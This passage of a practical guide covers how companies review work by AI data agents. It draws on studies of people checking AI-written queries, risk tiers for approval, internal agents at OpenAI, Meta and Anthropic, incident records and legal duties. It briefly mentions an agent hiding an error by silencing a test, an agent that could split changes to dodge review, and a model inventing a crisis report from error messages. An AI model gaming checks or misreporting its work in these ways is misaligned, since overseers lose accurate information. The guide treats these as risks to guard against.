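People do better when they know a query is wrong and have a strong model to help. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 16 people tried to repair difficult faulty queries, with up to 20 minutes for each. With ChatGPT, they finished 32 of 43 tasks and got 23 right. With only a search engine, they finished 5 of 16 and got one right. GPT-5.4 alone was 90–100% accurate on the same queries.

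People may have done worse than the model partly because they often gave it too little information. In 33 of 60 prompts about SQL, they included all or part of a query but neither the task requirements nor the table's columns. Some did this on purpose, to keep control of the work. But a model can't check whether a query answers a question it wasn't given, so a reviewer who asks an AI for a second opinion should include the original request.

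Sullivan and colleagues also found that the median participant spent 5.5 minutes understanding the task and the query, and 1.3 minutes verifying a solution. At that pace, the reviewer with six minutes per change would have about half a minute left to verify it. But the queries were deliberately hard, and half the participants had less than a year's experience with SQL.

Managers who can't read code have to rely on the agent's explanation. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses by an older open model, Llama 3.1 70B. The participants saw a plain-language account of the method and results. They were warned that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three who did best earned a bonus. They found no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some of the serious ones.

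Noticing many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey, which divided the explanation into clear steps, eight of nine people noticed. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine did, perhaps because there was more to read. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks, so the safest conclusion is that layout matters and more information is not always better.

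Other attempts to help reviewers have had mixed results. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) found that tools for handling faulty queries did not make people significantly more accurate at repairing them. But Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an experiment with SQLucid, a tool that links each part of a query to an explanation the user can edit. Its users completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for users of two older tools.

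Experts also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field judged each of 40 analyses by AI agents. Their agreement was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Whether an analysis passes can therefore depend on who reviews it. A company can reduce this problem by writing down what reviewers should reject, such as a figure from a table other than the agreed one.

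### Sorting work by risk

A company can save its reviewers' time for the work where a mistake would do the most harm. Three questions are enough for a first sort:

- Can someone undo the result, including anything people or programs do because of it?
- Does the work use or reveal sensitive data, such as salaries or customers' addresses?
- Who will rely on the result, and for what?

The most worrying answer should determine the review. A chart of individual salaries needs approval even if it changes no data and only one person asked for it. The shop might sort three pieces of work like this:

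| | Exploratory chart | Change to a shared table | Figure for the annual accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, it changes nothing | The table yes, stock orders based on it perhaps not | Only by publicly correcting the accounts |
| Sensitive data? | No, only monthly totals | Some, in the underlying orders | Confidential until publication |
| Who relies on it? | One analyst looking for ideas | Everyone who uses the dashboard, forecast or bonus scheme | Owners, lenders and the tax office |
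| Review | None in advance, but a label reads "not reviewed" | The table's owner approves the six-part review page | A second person recalculates the figure from the source data, and the head of finance signs it off |

The second person should start from finance's definition, without seeing the agent's query. Someone who reads the query first may accept its assumptions, as models did when they wrote tests for their own code.

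Finished work can also change category when it is put to a new use. If the analyst pastes the chart into a presentation for the bank, the bank may base a loan on a figure nobody has checked. The label therefore has to be part of the image, and the new use should trigger a review.

The agent should not choose the category for its own work. Software can usually assign it based on the tables involved and where the result will go. For instance, the account that publishes to shared tables can reject any change that lacks an approval. The software should also group related changes, or an agent could split a large change into small ones that each look harmless.

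Suppose that of the 40 daily changes, 25 need no approval, 13 affect shared tables and take 20 minutes each to review, and two affect financial figures and take an hour each. The reviews take 6 hours and 20 minutes instead of 13 hours and 20 minutes. That is still most of one person's working day, so the shop needs either a second reviewer or fewer changes.

Someone should also check a random sample of the work that skips approval, in case the sorting is wrong. If 5% of that work contains a serious mistake, a weekly sample of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one mistake, rising to 87% over four weeks. Sampling helps measure the error rate, but it will miss most individual errors.

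### What companies with internal agents do

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have described the data agents their staff use. All three sell or promote AI, and outsiders have not checked these descriptions.

The companies rely heavily on showing users how the agent reached an answer. In *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) write that the agent lists its assumptions and steps with each answer and links to the query results. It asks for clarification when a request is unclear. If nobody replies, it picks a default, such as a date range of the last seven or 30 days, so the list of assumptions is the most important part to read.

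Meta's analytics agent provides the SQL behind every figure it produces, according to the company's account *Inside Meta's Home Grown AI Analytics Agent* (2026). About 77% of Meta's data scientists and data engineers use the agent each week, according to the same account, but about five times as many users come from other jobs. Many of those people probably can't read SQL, which weakens the safeguard.

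Meta therefore also lets teams write rules in ordinary language, such as a requirement to exclude test data. A separate AI checks the answer against these rules before the user sees it. Experts write each rule once, and it applies to every user of that set-up. But these rules are less dependable than rules in code, because a model checks them.

Anthropic uses a second AI to challenge every query, according to a blog post by the analytics vendor CorralData. This raised accuracy by 6% but used 32% more tokens and made answers 72% slower. A footer on each answer names its sources. Anthropic reportedly requires a person to approve anything that reaches its leadership, so the need for human approval depends on how the work will be used.

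Anthropic reports that Claude handles 95% of its business analytics queries, with about 95% accuracy. InfoQ (2026) adds that accuracy was 21% before the company gave the agent written instructions on its workflows and business context. At 95% accuracy, about 50 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and a footer naming the right table does not show which ones. Anthropic warns that connecting an agent directly to a warehouse can create "a false sense of precision".

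OpenAI limits what its data agent can change more tightly than what it can answer. Emma Tang, the company's head of data infrastructure, told VentureBeat that the agent can write only to a temporary test area that OpenAI regularly wipes. She called the model's overconfidence "a really big problem" because it tends to choose a table too early. Employees report wrong results, and the model also grades its own work. Tang thinks it grades fairly well, but the experiments on judge models described earlier are a reason for caution.

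Meta has moved human oversight of long jobs to the start. Meta (2026) describes a different agent that builds models for ranking advertisements. Engineers use a checklist to approve its access before a run, then check on it occasionally. The agent pauses or stops when it reaches a limit on computing costs.

Neither OpenAI's nor Meta's account of its analytics agent reports how often users catch a wrong answer. ZenML's *Agentic Transformation of Enterprise Data Analytics at Scale*, a summary of a talk by a Meta director, reports that queries by agents at Meta increased thirtyfold in six months, and people can't have increased their reading of the answers nearly as fast.

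### Records and incident reviews

When someone questions a figure months later, the company must be able to reconstruct both the calculation and the approval. The trace covers the calculation. The approval record should name the reviewer and the exact version they approved, and include a copy of the review page as it looked at the time. Without that page, nobody can tell whether the reviewer overlooked the 30 changed September figures or was never shown them.

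Records also help people learn from mistakes. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 incidents in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner summaries by chat. In one incident, error messages got into the assistant's notes, and the model turned them into a report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 governance checks, which test whether it follows its owner's rules, but someone reading the output discovered about 70% of the failures.

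Wu found that the governance checks would have prevented none of the first 15 incidents, though they gave a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases (87%).

These figures concern a single personal assistant, whose owner judged the incidents with an AI model's help. The study included only failures that had got past the automated checks, so a score near zero was almost inevitable and does not show that checks prevent nothing. The more useful finding is that checks mostly cover mistakes someone has already seen, so a company also needs people who read the output as its users would. Wu sets aside half an hour a week for this.

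For each incident, Wu records what triggered it, what made it spread, what hid it, how long it lasted and who noticed it. In the shop's earlier case, the empty refund column triggered the error, the shared revenue table spread it, and the agent hid it by silencing the test. Asking the payment provider for a better file would fix only the trigger, so the next faulty file could do the same damage.

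A new check needs testing too. Wu deliberately broke something and the check for it still passed, which revealed 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and always passing. The shop can test its own check by adding a duplicate order to a test copy and confirming that the pipeline stops.

### Who is legally responsible

Responsibility for an agent's work stays with the company and with particular people in it, because an agent can't sign accounts or pay a fine. The main laws on business data apply to a figure regardless of how the company produced it.

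The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States to certify its financial reports. Management must also assess each year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor examines them too. The rules on internal control require records that reflect transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. If an agent calculates a figure in the accounts, its permissions, its checks and the approval of its work become part of those controls. These requirements do not apply to a small private shop, but its directors are still normally responsible for its accounts.

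Large banks have more specific duties. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles on risk data in 2013. Under these principles, banks should define their data consistently, reconcile risk figures with their sources and have someone independent validate the process. An agent that picks a different table on each run would make all three difficult.

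When an agent builds a model, for instance to predict which borrowers will default, rules on models apply. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, in effect since May 2024, cover banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. These banks must keep an inventory of models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and make a named senior manager responsible for the overall model risk framework. A simple SQL total is probably not a model under these principles, but the bank must decide that and document its decision.

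Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that decides why and how to use personal data remains responsible for it when an outside provider runs the agent. The company must keep the data accurate and be able to show that it complies.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. If the shop's agent decides which customers may pay later, the article could cover those decisions. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so companies should check the version in force.

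A manager who clicks "approve" on every refusal provides no real check on the decisions. European data protection authorities expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change a decision, and to actually consider the case. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that even calculating a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A reviewer with 40 cases and no time to read them may therefore fail to meet the legal standard, as well as being ineffective in practice.

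Inside the company, each shared table and each published figure needs a named owner who has the authority to refuse a change and the time to review it. Without both, naming an owner only determines who gets blamed for a bad change.
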